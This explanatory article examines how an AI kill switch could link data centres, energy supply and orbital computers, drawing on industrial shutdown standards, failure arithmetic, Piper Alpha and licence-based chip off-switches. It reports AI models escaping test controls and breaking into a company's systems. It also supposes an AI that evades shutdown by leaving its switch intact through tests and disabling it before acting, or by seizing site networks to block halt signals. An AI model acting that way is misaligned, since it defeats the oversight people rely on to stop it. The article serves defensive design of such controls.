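# Kill switches that span data centres, energy supply and orbital computers

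## What a kill switch across several layers would have to do

An AI kill switch stops an artificial intelligence system in an emergency. The phrase comes from machinery, where one large switch can stop everything on a factory floor, and people now use it for anything from a command that ends a program to disconnecting a whole data centre. Interest in the idea grew during 2026. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, models developed by OpenAI got past controls that should have kept them off the internet during cybersecurity tests that July, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that by mid-September Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, had raised the idea of mandatory kill switches.

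A kill switch across several layers would link the separate shutdown mechanisms of data centres, energy supply and orbital computers. An order to stop would pass between a data centre and the generators and grid lines that feed it, in either direction, and on to computers in orbit. No one appears to operate such a system. Some of its parts exist, in industrial emergency shutdown, grid disconnection and satellite command, and a few authors have proposed others. Any account of the combined system is therefore a proposal or an inference from those precedents.

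Suppose a company runs a dangerous AI system in a single data centre. Gas turbines on the site supply the electricity, batteries cover short gaps, and a line to the public grid stands in reserve. Part of the service runs on processors aboard solar-powered satellites. A regulator with the necessary authority issues a halt order, which is a decision that the system must stop. A halt signal conveys the order to the equipment, either by sending a message or by withdrawing one that the equipment depends on. The signal could go to any of six layers, which are the levels at which computing can stop. The results in the table are inferred from how such equipment ordinarily works.

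| Layer | What the stop does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | The company ends the model's processes and refuses new requests | The servers and their power; the satellites, unless the same command covers them |
| Chip | The AI processors on the ground refuse to compute | Ordinary processors, storage and network links; the satellites |
| Building | Breakers between the batteries and the server halls cut the electricity | The turbines, now without a load; the satellites |
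| Grid | The utility opens the line to the site | Nearly everything, because the turbines carry the load |
| Power plant | The turbines shut down | The servers, first on batteries and then on the grid line; the satellites |
| Satellite | The operator commands the onboard processors off | The whole data centre |

No single stop is enough here. Cutting the electricity inside the building and commanding the satellites to turn off would be enough if both worked. Using the energy supply alone is harder, because someone has to cut off the turbines, the grid line and the batteries, and nobody on the ground can cut the satellites' power. Control over the energy supply is still useful as a backup, because if the AI system has gained control of the site's management software, a stop at the service layer may fail or the system may reverse it.

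At every layer, a switch stops only hardware that someone has located and that the signal can reach. If a copy of the model had already moved to a rented server on another continent, all six stops could work and the system would still keep running.

### Computation, communications and power

Stopping a computation ends the program but leaves the machine on and the model in storage, so anyone with access can start it again. Cutting communications leaves the program running but prevents it from sending messages, moving money or copying itself elsewhere. Cutting the power stops both the computing and the communications, but it also shuts down the monitoring equipment that investigators would want, and the model remains on the disks.

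Computer security firms already treat these as separate jobs. In November 2026, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched a product for stopping misbehaving agents, which are AI programs that act on their own. The company claims that a defender can end the agent, block it from launching again and cut its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. These claims cover agents inside one organisation. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised that, as well as stopping agents' processes, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, Gulf News reported.

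A kill switch does not retrieve what a system has already sent. In a hypothetical example from Gulf News, an agent passes a payment instruction to another system, and stopping the agent may not stop the payment.

For the satellites in the invented case, it would be safer to command the processors off, confirm that the command worked, and only then cut the radio link. Cutting the link first would isolate the onboard program from its users, but the operator could no longer command the processors off. This order is unnecessary if the design requires permission to run, also called a dead-man's switch, because the equipment stops unless it keeps receiving fresh authorisation, so cutting the link would halt it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that makers could build such a requirement into each data-centre chip, with a message due from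 the authorities every minute.

A halt also differs from a slowdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover both. It would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" dangerous systems, in the words of ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. A throttled system still acts, but more slowly or for fewer users. Throttling may be the right response when the problem is speed or overload, but it is a poor one when a system needs only a few more minutes to copy itself to computers elsewhere. Calls to slow the development of new models are a separate matter, since a company could train its next model more slowly while running its current one at full speed.

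### The two directions

In a bidirectional halt, a stop at either the computing end or the energy end also acts on the other.

In the invented case, a shutdown might spread from computing to energy when the company halts the model service and the same signal closes the turbines' fuel valves and opens the breakers on the grid line and the batteries. The valves and breakers are final elements, the devices that physically do the stopping. If halting the service worked, the servers were already idle, so cutting the power protects against a restart, but only if a person has to reset the valves and breakers by hand.

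Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes something similar for all large-scale power generation and distribution. People would control a physical rapid shutdown that no cyberattack alone could bypass, and restarting would require physical authentication by two people. He offers this as an example of a condition that would keep control recoverable, and leaves the engineering to experts.

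In the opposite direction, the halt starts at the turbines. Either they trip, meaning their protective equipment shuts them down automatically, or the plant's operator stops them under a halt order. On an ordinary site, the batteries would then take over, the grid line would follow, and software might move the work to other machines. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that software engineers plan explicitly for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. A bidirectional halt has to prevent this response, so the signal from the power plant would stop the servers before the batteries could carry them and bar the satellites from picking up the work.

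Turbines also trip for ordinary mechanical reasons. If every loss of generation halted the computing, a worn bearing could trigger the kill switch when there was no emergency, which is called a spurious trip. The halt signal therefore has to be more than a loss of power, and the servers need a reliable way to distinguish the two.

Gruetzemacher comes nearest to linking the layers. In a footnote, he considers a case where authorities have stopped an incident by cutting the power without disabling the networks. They might then disable the networks before restoring the power, so that the system stays contained when the machines come back on. People following a plan would link the layers in this case, and he describes no two-way signal between them.

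### Systems that have spread

Stopping a system in a known place looks manageable. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and a global one "almost impossible". Cutting off the electricity locally may be harder than he suggests. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost the grid. In the work on emergency response, too, the hard cases begin when nobody knows where all the copies are.

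Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list finding the hardware first among their emergency measures. Most of the paper, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, is about a coordinated halt by governments to dangerous AI development, but an appendix covers emergency shutdown. They suggest locating a rogue system by tracing its internet address, helped by tools that detect AI-written text. The system might have reached only a few data centres that are easy to find, but if many copies are running on home computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), they concede that tracking it down could be "effectively impossible".

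Their next measure is to slow the spread, for instance by having cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms check that customers are real, identifiable people. For a system that has escaped the data centres anyway, they name some last resorts for further research: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyberweapons. They do not claim that any would work. Their last measure is circuit breakers for the stock market, the power grid and supply chains, so that a failure an AI system starts in one does not cascade.

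Authorities could locate much of the hardware before any emergency. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues published preliminary grades for the technical readiness of various measures. They judged that tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres faced no technological hurdles. They gave their lowest grade, for measures without a functional prototype, to secure hardware for remotely verifying a chip's location. These grades suggest that records and inspections are the more promising way to find hardware in data centres, but they would do little about a botnet.

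In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what options remain once a system has spread worldwide. He considers only those that might reach the whole globe and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. This excludes cutting power to data centres, which he regards as a local measure.

The most violent option Vermeer considers is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Vermeer read the area off a chart in a 2010 technical report and calls the figure of 150 notional, but the argument holds even if either number is far off. Buildings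 weaken the pulse, and metal siding without windows reduces the field tenfold, so the servers might survive while the public grid did not. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

Shutting down the internet would leave the AI running and try to isolate its copies from one another. Vermeer examines three ways of doing it:

- The largest network operators could withdraw the routing announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
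- Twelve organisations run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored records expired. An AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Crews could disconnect the physical exchange points where networks meet, of which more than 1,000 are active, and the landing points of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private fibre and satellite links would still carry some.

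Vermeer's analysis covers satellites only as communication links that would survive. It does not cover an AI that computes in orbit, which would keep running on its own power after an internet shutdown.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Some would multiply and use up the computing capacity it needs. Others, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find and delete it. He considers these tools highly speculative, but relatively more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown. A hunter with enough freedom to keep up with its target might itself escape human control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should arrange coordinated local and national responses beforehand. Cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than the pulse if the targets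 are known. His analysis rests on assumptions rather than experiments, but the obstacles he lists are concrete enough to make his pessimism hard to dismiss.

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, proposes a framework for how authorities should respond when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. Authorities would first contain the system by attacking what it needs to run: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. These are listed roughly in order of how much collateral damage shutting them down would cause, with power causing the most. Authorities should lift the containment only after they have neutralised the threat, because a dormant system could start again when the machines do.

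The method depends on the cause. For accidents, such as AI programs interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, he wants circuit breakers, automatic stops that are quick to reset. For a system that works to defeat its operators, he prefers deliberate escalation, with higher officials authorising each harsher step. He sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within a single facility. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure, including power, and could harm billions of people who depend on it for medicine, food and water. As a rule of thumb, before a measure is used, the incident should be doing about as much damage as the measure would.

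Disconnecting a data centre with its own turbines from the grid achieves almost nothing. Stopping the turbines does shut it down, and under that scheme this stays within Class 0 because it harms few people beyond the site's owner and its customers. Shutting down a data centre that shares its supply with a city falls outside Class 0 if the only available switch also cuts off the city.

The same difference in consequences affects how the switch should behave when it fails. Gruetzemacher holds that a compromised circuit breaker should disconnect by default. At one site, a false alarm would then mean losing some hours of computing. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for a Class 2 shutdown because of the damage a false positive would do, and would keep them for extreme cases, such as when people had already lost the ability to carry out containment themselves.

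## How industrial plants shut down in an emergency

Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms have equipment used only to shut them down. This equipment, called a safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, logic and final elements, separate from the normal controls, that bring the plant to a safe state. The international standard IEC 61508 guides the design of electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to plants that process chemicals, oil and gas. The first part of IEC 61511, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), contains the definitions and the requirements for hardware and programming.

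Emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants are the closest thing to a kill switch that has been in use for decades, and engineers can estimate how often the systems will fail.

### One trip, from sensor to valve

On a vessel that separates gas from oil, the normal control system reads the pressure and adjusts a valve on the inlet. If the valve jams open, the pressure climbs, and the control system's repeated commands to close it have no effect.

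The safety system has its own pressure sensors. When their readings pass a set limit, a dedicated computer called a logic solver cuts the current to a small electrical valve. This releases the compressed air holding open a much larger shutdown valve, and a spring closes the larger valve, which stops gas from entering the vessel. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, published by ABB, which makes such equipment, describes the same chain of sensor, logic solver and final element, and notes that a refinery may have dozens or hundreds of such chains.

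The jammed control valve shows why engineers keep the two systems apart. If the safety system had relied on that valve too, it would have failed when it was needed. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group that promotes good use of the standards, says separation helps reduce common-cause failures and systematic ones, such as design mistakes. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, allows an emergency shutdown system to exchange signals with other systems only if faults in those systems cannot harm it. It also wants a manual trigger that is physically different from the programmable parts, so that a button still works when the software has failed. A halt command that runs through a data centre's ordinary management software would meet neither requirement.

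In the example, current flows to the small valve for as long as the plant runs, and removing that current trips the plant. This is the usual arrangement. A cut cable, a dead power supply or a leak in the air line then has the same effect as a trip, so many faults in the safety system stop the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. Permission to run applies the same principle to messages. The drawback is that the plant also stops when a cable breaks and nothing else is wrong. Where a mistaken trip would itself be dangerous, engineers often design the trip to require power instead. Systems that flood a room with extinguishing gas typically work this way, because a false release could suffocate someone inside. They need a dependable power supply and constant checks on their wiring.

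After the shutdown valve closes, the pressure in the vessel falls back below the limit. If the valve then reopened by itself, the pressure would climb again and the cycle would repeat. The logic solver therefore latches, meaning it holds the tripped state until a person resets it. At many plants the reset is a button or lever beside the valve, so someone has to walk to the equipment before restarting it.

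A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and if corrosion has seized it, nothing in the control room will show this. Engineers call the fault a dangerous undetected failure because it would prevent a shutdown and no automatic check reveals it. To find such faults, technicians carry out a proof test, in which they trigger the shutdown function and watch whether the valve closes. A full test interrupts production, so operators usually schedule it for maintenance periods. Between full tests, some operators move the valve through a small part of its travel, which would reveal a seized valve but not one that leaks when closed.

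### Levels of shutdown

Designers arrange a plant's shutdowns in levels, because stopping everything whenever anything goes wrong would make the plant unusable. Control and Instrumentation's *Shutdown Level Hierarchy & Shutdown Philosophy* gives the example of an overheated pump motor, which may not justify shutting down the whole plant and sending its gas to the flare. Instrumentation Tools' *Types of Safety Shutdown System* lists three levels for an offshore platform: process shutdown, emergency shutdown and, at the top, abandonment of the platform. According to both, a shutdown at one level always includes those below it and never starts one above it.

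Havtil requires the chain of command between the levels to be unambiguous, and for parts of the design it refers operators to NORSOK S-001, the Norwegian standard for technical safety offshore. Engineers record the chain in a cause-and-effect table. Each row is an event that the sensors or the crew might report, and each column is an action by the equipment. The table also specifies the system's logic. Kongsberg's *Oil and gas Emergency ShutDown system*, the manufacturer's product description, explains that the system turns input signals into actions according to the installation's cause-and-effect charts. The invented, much simplified example below has a cross wherever the event in the row triggers the action in the column.

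| Cause | Stop the pump | Stop processing | Close wells and pipelines | Shut down main power and sound the alarm to abandon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump motor too hot | X | | | |
| Pressure too high in a main vessel | X | X | | |
| Confirmed fire in the process area | X | X | X | |
| Manager orders abandonment | X | X | X | X |

A real table can have hundreds of rows. It is useful because people can argue over each cross before an emergency, and testers can check each one afterwards.

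A bidirectional halt can fit the rule about levels if the halt order has its own row at the top. Without that row, it seems to break the rule, because a stop at the power plant acts on the computing. With it, a worn turbine bearing would stop only the turbine, but a halt order would stop the turbines, the servers and the processors in orbit, whether it entered the system at the data centre or at the power plant. This arrangement is an inference from offshore practice, and it leaves open how equipment at one end would verify that a signal from the other was a genuine halt order.

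### How often the switch would fail

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a shutdown function does not work when it is needed. As an illustration, suppose a channel, meaning one complete path to a trip, has dangerous undetected failures at a rate λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 57 years. Technicians test it once a year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours.

The chance that the channel has failed is close to zero just after a successful test and grows to λτ, or about 1.75%, just before the next one. The average over the year is half of that, λτ/2, or 8.8×10⁻³, so the channel would fail about once in 114 demands. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the same term from downtime in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, because a channel that fails at a random moment between tests stays broken for half the interval on average.

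In one-out-of-two voting, either of two identical channels can cause the trip. The system fails only when both channels have failed, and the chance of that at a time t after the test is (λt)². The average over the year is (λτ)²/3, or 1.0×10⁻⁴. If that were all, adding the second channel would make failure 86 times less likely.

Some faults also disable both channels at once. A technician may miscalibrate both sensors in the same way, or both valves may come from a bad batch. The standards account for this with a factor β, the share of failures that have a common cause. With β at 5%, shared failures add βλτ/2, or 4.4×10⁻⁴, to the probability that the system fails when it is needed.

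In two-out-of-three voting, the plant trips when any two of three channels signal a trip. Three different pairs of channels could prevent a trip if both channels failed, compared with one pair in one-out-of-two voting, so independent failures contribute three times as much to the probability that the plant fails to trip.

| Arrangement | Formula for the PFD | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | PFD |
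|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λτ/2 | 8.76×10⁻³ | (no second channel) | 8.76×10⁻³ |
| One-out-of-two | (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 | 1.02×10⁻⁴ | 4.38×10⁻⁴ | 5.40×10⁻⁴ |
| Two-out-of-three | (λτ)² + βλτ/2 | 3.07×10⁻⁴ | 4.38×10⁻⁴ | 7.45×10⁻⁴ |

These are simplified versions of the formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). They leave out faults that automatic checks detect, treat repairs as instantaneous, and omit a small correction that removes shared failures from the independent part.

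IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs), which are a factor of ten apart. For functions that seldom have to act, SIL 2 means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, and SIL 3 means one between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. Kongsberg puts the typical requirement for an offshore emergency shutdown at SIL 2 or 3. On these numbers, a single channel would fall within SIL 2 and both voting arrangements within SIL 3. A real function has less margin than this suggests, because its PFD is the sum of the PFDs of its sensors, logic and final elements, and because the standards also set requirements besides PFD.

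Common-cause failure accounts for 81% of the one-out-of-two PFD, so adding a third channel, with any one of the three able to cause the trip, would only lower the PFD from 5.4×10⁻⁴ to 4.4×10⁻⁴. Halving β, the share of failures that have a common cause, would lower it to 3.2×10⁻⁴ with two channels, perhaps by buying them from different makers and having different crews maintain them. Testing twice a year instead would lower it to 2.4×10⁻⁴. The result depends heavily on β, and 5% is only an assumption. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives values for different kinds of equipment based on operating experience, which are a better starting point than a single round number.

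The same arithmetic applies to a kill switch with several layers. Suppose an operator could stop a system by shutting off any one of three layers (the model service, the chips or the building's electricity), and each shutdown fails as often as the single channel above. If the failures were fully independent, all three would fail together about once in 750,000 demands. If 5% of each layer's failures had a common cause, such as one administrator's password that works on all three, the figure would be about once in 2,300.

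Two-out-of-three voting is slightly more likely to fail when needed than one-out-of-two, and it requires more equipment. Plants still choose it because it avoids spurious trips. With one-out-of-two, a false alarm from either channel stops the plant, so the second channel roughly doubles the number of spurious trips. With two-out-of-three, one faulty channel alone cannot stop the plant, and technicians can repair it before a second one fails.

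If each channel produced false alarms at an illustrative rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, with 5% of them shared, a plant with a hundred one-out-of-two functions would have about three and a half spurious trips a year. With two-out-of-three throughout, it would have about one every eleven years. Those trips cost money, and each restart carries risk. Lundteigen (2007) presents PDS, a Norwegian calculation method whose main objectives include measuring lost production as well as safety. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* that it provides formulas for both the rate of spurious trips and failure on demand.

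The loss of safety may be larger than the table shows. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting because three channels have more combinations that a shared fault could disable. His formula gives 1.2×10⁻³ for the same inputs, which would lower the function from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Anyone designing a halt for a data centre would face the same choice of voting scheme, and would first have to decide how many false shutdowns a year are tolerable.

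Skipping the tests would do more damage than either choice. If nobody tested a single channel for ten years, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be about one in twelve. A kill switch that its owners install but never test becomes less reliable in the same way, even if every part worked on the first day.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea about 120 miles from Aberdeen, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's report to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

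The sequence began with a pump trip and an attempt to restart. Piper had two pumps, one running and one on standby, to push condensate (a liquid that separates from the gas) into the oil export pipeline. Without them, Piper and two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, would have had to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. That day the standby pump was out of service for maintenance. Workers had also removed its pressure relief valve, and a metal plate almost certainly covered the open pipe.

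At about 21:45 the working pump tripped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew the other pump was out of service, but apparently not that its relief valve was missing, because a separate permit covered that job. The inquiry could not establish exactly what they did next, since most of the evidence sank and no senior manager survived. According to *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), the inquiry concluded that the most likely cause of the first explosion was a leak of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate past the loose plate. A manual reset would not have prevented this, because it leaves the restart to a person who may not know what state the equipment is in.

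The explosion on Piper Alpha, at about 22:00, wrecked the control room and cut communications with the other platforms. Before he escaped, the control room operator pressed the emergency stop, which should have isolated the platform from its wells and the main oil pipeline. The gas pipelines to Tartan and Claymore had separate buttons, which nobody pressed, but their valves probably closed anyway when the explosion cut the power. At least two valves seem not to have closed properly. Sylvester-Evans, whose firm investigated the causes for the Crown, wrote in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (1990) that he suspected the valve on the Claymore gas line had stayed open, since the flare went on burning. He also thought the valve on the main oil export pipe might not have closed fully.

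The leak in the oil export valve mattered because the other platforms kept pumping. Oil from Tartan flowed to Claymore, and the combined stream joined Piper's oil at a junction on the way to a terminal in Orkney. Some of that oil flowed back through Piper's leaking valve onto the burning platform, where it ran out of a broken pipe and formed a burning pool beneath the gas lines. At about 22:20 the heat burst the gas line from Tartan, and Macleod and Richardson judge that Piper Alpha was doomed from then on. Tartan started to shut down its oil production at about 22:40, and Claymore did so at about 23:00, an hour after the first explosion.

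Pressing the button on Piper had no effect on Tartan or Claymore, where people had to find out about the emergency and then decide to stop. The managers of both platforms knew of the explosion and fire shortly before 22:20, but chose to keep producing until they had orders from Aberdeen. So the loss of communications, which Macleod and Richardson give as the reason for the delay, cannot fully explain it. Claymore pumped for longer than Tartan, even though Occidental operated both Claymore and Piper while Texaco operated Tartan, so company boundaries do not explain the delay either.

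Macleod and Richardson believe that shutting the oil lines between the platforms sooner would probably have made a difference. But if the managers learned of the fire only a few minutes before the gas line burst, even an immediate decision would probably have come too late to save it. Saving it would have required stopping the pumps within the first minutes after 22:00, without waiting for a telephone call. An automatic signal from Piper's emergency stop to the other platforms might have stopped them in time, if the signal had survived the explosion. Even that might not have been enough, because the main oil line still held around 70,000 tonnes of oil.

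A data centre and the power plant that feeds it could repeat this mistake if each site's cause-and-effect table covers its own emergencies but not the other site's. Even if both tables cover both sites, a shift manager who believes that only head office can stop production will lose time that the equipment could have saved.

Piper's fire pumps also failed. They could start automatically, but for years the crew had switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that no diver would be sucked into an intake. Divers were in the water so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time. Other rigs switched to manual only temporarily, when divers were working close to the intakes. On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept anyone from reaching the pumps, and the platform's own system put no water on the fire. *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* (Paté-Cornell, 1993)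 traces most of the errors behind the disaster to the organisation, its procedures and its culture. A PFD calculation covers none of this, because it assumes that the protection has been left switched on.

### Heat that remains after a trip

Faster action on the gas lines would almost certainly not have saved Piper Alpha. Macleod and Richardson explain that the other platforms could not have released the pressure in the lines quickly enough. Closing a valve stops the flow but does not remove the gas already in the line, and Sylvester-Evans gives a total of almost 2,000 tonnes for the three lines.

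A nuclear reactor shows the same problem more clearly. In a pressurised water reactor, a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the protection system cuts the current, the rods fall in under their own weight and end the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are still radioactive and keep giving off heat. Textbook approximations put this decay heat at between 6 and 7% of full thermal power immediately after shutdown, about 1.5% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first, 45 after an hour and 12 after a day.

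Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and no switch can stop it, so a cooling system has to carry the heat away. When the earthquake struck Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically, as intended. The tsunami that followed knocked out most of the backup power for cooling, and all three cores melted over the next few days.

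A kill switch that covers both a data centre and its power supply has to leave some of the power plant's equipment running. If a reactor fed the site, a halt order could trip the reactor but would have to leave its cooling on. Gas turbines need less, but after a stop operators typically keep the hot shaft turning slowly for hours so that it does not bend, and keep oil flowing to the bearings. A signal that opened every breaker on the site at once could wreck the generators it was meant to stop, so the final elements have to separate the supply to the servers from the supply to the plant's own equipment. The design also has to handle the sudden loss of load when the servers stop drawing power from a generator that is still running.

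### Where the comparison weakens

An industrial plant usually has a known safe state, which engineers can specify before building anything. For the vessel in the example, it is a closed inlet and falling pressure. The reactor's safe state is harder to maintain but just as well understood. For an AI system, shutting down all processors at one site is safe only if no copies are running elsewhere. Switching the system off is also hazardous if a hospital or power grid depends on it.

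The PFD formulas are also valid only if failures are unrelated to emergencies. A yearly test and a failure rate are then enough to estimate the chance that the two coincide. Corrosion meets this condition because it seizes a valve at a rate that has nothing to do with when the pressure will rise. But an AI system, unlike a vessel, could work to avoid shutdown by leaving the switch intact through every test and disabling it just before acting. Human attackers have already targeted this kind of equipment. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

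Deliberate attack also raises the common-cause share. An adversary that can disable one channel can probably disable an identical second one. At a β of 100%, the formula for one-out-of-two gives about the same PFD as a single channel. Even that figure is too low for an attack, because it is based on random failures at 2×10⁻⁶ per hour.

How far the industrial numbers apply therefore depends on what the AI system can reach. A mechanical breaker with a hand-operated reset and no network connection still fails mostly through wear, so a yearly test is good evidence of whether it will work. A stop command that runs on the same servers as the model might pass the same test every year, but if the model had reason to cooperate in a drill, those passes would be weak evidence that the command would work in a real emergency.

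## How a halt signal is sent, checked and passed on

An issuer can halt equipment by sending a command to stop or by not renewing its permission to run. If a message is lost, equipment that relies on a stop command keeps running, while equipment that needs renewed permission halts.

Whoever controls the equipment can usually block a halt signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch for an AI chip, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that chips may be in unknown places, behind shielding and off the internet. An AI system that had taken over a site's network could block signals as easily as the owner.

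A halt command can take effect in under a second, whereas hardware that needs a licence to run can keep running until the licence expires. A sensible design would probably use both, sending a command for speed and relying on expiry if someone blocks the command.

### Missed messages

Suppose a site should receive a renewal every 10 minutes and halts when three in a row fail to arrive. If the issuer decides to halt the site just after sending a renewal, the site misses the renewals due 10, 20 and 30 minutes later and halts at the third, so the delay is up to about 30 minutes.

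Suppose also that the network loses 1% of renewals, each independently of the others. The chance of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. A year has 52,560 renewals, so a site would halt by mistake about 0.05 times a year, or once every 19 years. A thousand sites would have about 50 false halts a year, roughly one a week.

| Renewal interval | Misses before a halt | Longest delay | False halts per site a year | False halts a year at 1,000 sites |
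|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 20 minutes | 5 | 5,000 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 30 minutes | 0.05 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 40 minutes | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 1 minute | 3 | 3 minutes | 0.5 | 500 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 5 minutes | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

The last row combines a halt within five minutes with almost no false halts only if renewals are lost independently of one another. If a digger cuts a site's cable, every renewal fails until someone repairs it, so five misses in a row are certain. If each of the thousand sites lost its link for more than five minutes twice a year, there would be 2,000 false halts a year instead of 0.05.

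An outage at the issuer is worse, because it halts every site at once. One broken service can make all thousand sites miss the same three renewals, whereas the chance of this would be 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ if losses were independent. A single outage of more than half an hour every ten years would add a thousand false halts at the same moment, an average of 100 a year, which is twice as many as random losses cause.

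Google's cloud had a failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. Its Service Control system authorises every request that software makes to Google's programming interfaces, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025*. Google ran Service Control separately in each region, which should have kept a fault in one region from affecting the others. But a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the system in all of them, according to the company's incident report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Backup issuers for a kill switch would need different software, or at least staggered updates, to avoid failing together in the same way.

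Google took 40 minutes to roll out a fix, so licences lasting half an hour would have expired first. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the outage's effects lasted from just before 11 am until after 6 pm Pacific time. Part of the delay came from systems overloading the infrastructure they depended on as they restarted. Google had left out the standard precaution against this, which makes each machine wait a random and increasing time before it tries again. A thousand halted sites all requesting new licences at once would cause the same problem.

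The outage did not directly affect infrastructure that customers already had running, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. Requiring permission to run would remove that protection, because machines already running would also depend on the authoriser.

When an authoriser does not respond, software companies often let the program run anyway. When a user opens an app on a Mac, the computer checks with Apple that the developer's certificate is still valid, and if it cannot reach Apple's server, it opens the app. This fallback failed in November 2020, when the servers were up but not responding correctly and apps would not launch, LWN reported. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) notes that apps also open unchecked if something blocks the route to the service. A kill switch cannot let a system keep running when the authoriser is unreachable, because anyone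 who wanted to keep the system running would block the route.

Designers can make the licence last longer. Petrie suggests days, which leaves time to restore contact through a satellite link or by carrying a storage device to the site. At the other extreme, Nitzberg suggests one message a minute. A one-day licence would have outlasted the Google outage, but it would be a poor defence against a system that needs an hour to copy itself elsewhere, unless a command to stop got through first.

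Expiry also needs a clock that the AI system cannot slow down or reset. Chip licences can avoid the need for a clock by expiring after a set amount of computation, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes.

### Signatures and replayed messages

Neither design is much use if anyone can write the messages. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges when a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

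The issuer digitally signs each message with a private key, and the equipment checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. If anyone alters the message, the check fails. Petrie would build the public key into the chip's circuits, so a thief who took the chip apart would find nothing that helps forge a licence.

A valid signature does not prove that a message is new. An attacker could record Monday's permission to run and send it again on Friday, after the issuer had stopped renewing it. In Petrie's design, the chip prevents this by generating a random number, called a nonce, for each request. The issuer signs a licence for that number only, and the chip rejects a licence for any other. Petrie estimates that a new 128-bit nonce has about a 10⁻²⁵ chance of matching any previously approved licence, even after a million chips have used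 licences for five years.

Replaying a genuine stop command, such as one from last year's drill, could shut down a healthy site. To prevent this, the issuer can number its commands, and the equipment can reject any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. The site cannot send a nonce instead, because it does not know when a command is coming. The signature should also cover the site's name, or a command meant for one data centre would work at another.

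A halt button inside the building doesn't need a signed order, because physical access to the button serves as authorisation. This is one reason to keep a local button even where most halt orders would come from outside.

### Approval by several keyholders

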